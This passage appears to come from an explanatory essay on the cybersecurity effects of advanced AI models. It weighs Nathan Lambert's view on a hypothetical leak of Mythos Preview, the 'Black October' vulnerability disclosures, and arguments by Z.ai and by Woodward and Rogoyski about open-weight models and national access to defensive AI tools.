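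The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that the danger justified so much alarm. Some weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have accelerated an existing problem, causing more security incidents but not a catastrophe. GLM-5.3 had by then crossed the same threshold, in his view, and there was little public sign that much had changed.

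By 30 October, Lambert was less comfortable with that argument. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures had led people to call the month "Black October", and incident responders were under strain. He still largely stood by his view, but said "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. To use the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI made with GLM-5.3, for example, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website.

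The months after GLM-5.3's release can't show what a leak in April would have done, because by August defenders had spent almost five months repairing software with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's models. If little happened afterwards, the danger may have been smaller than people feared, or the repairs may have worked. The October disclosures also don't show that open-weight models caused harm, because defenders disclose flaws too, and Lambert doesn't trace the disclosures to GLM-5.3.

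Restricted release also lets a few companies choose whom to protect. Z.ai argues that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a handful of closed-model providers shouldn't control those tools. This is partly a sales pitch, but Glasswing's selected partners have an advantage over organisations outside the programme. A hospital or small software company without access must wait for others to find and fix flaws in the products it uses, and there may be nobody checking the software it wrote itself.

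Countries can be in the same position. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and the June directive showed that a foreign government can remove that access within days. Most countries can't train their own leading models, because the cost rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for the most advanced systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capacity and open-weight models as a fallback. If allies can't rely on American models, they have more reason to build their defences on Chinese open-weight ones, which nobody can switch off remotely.
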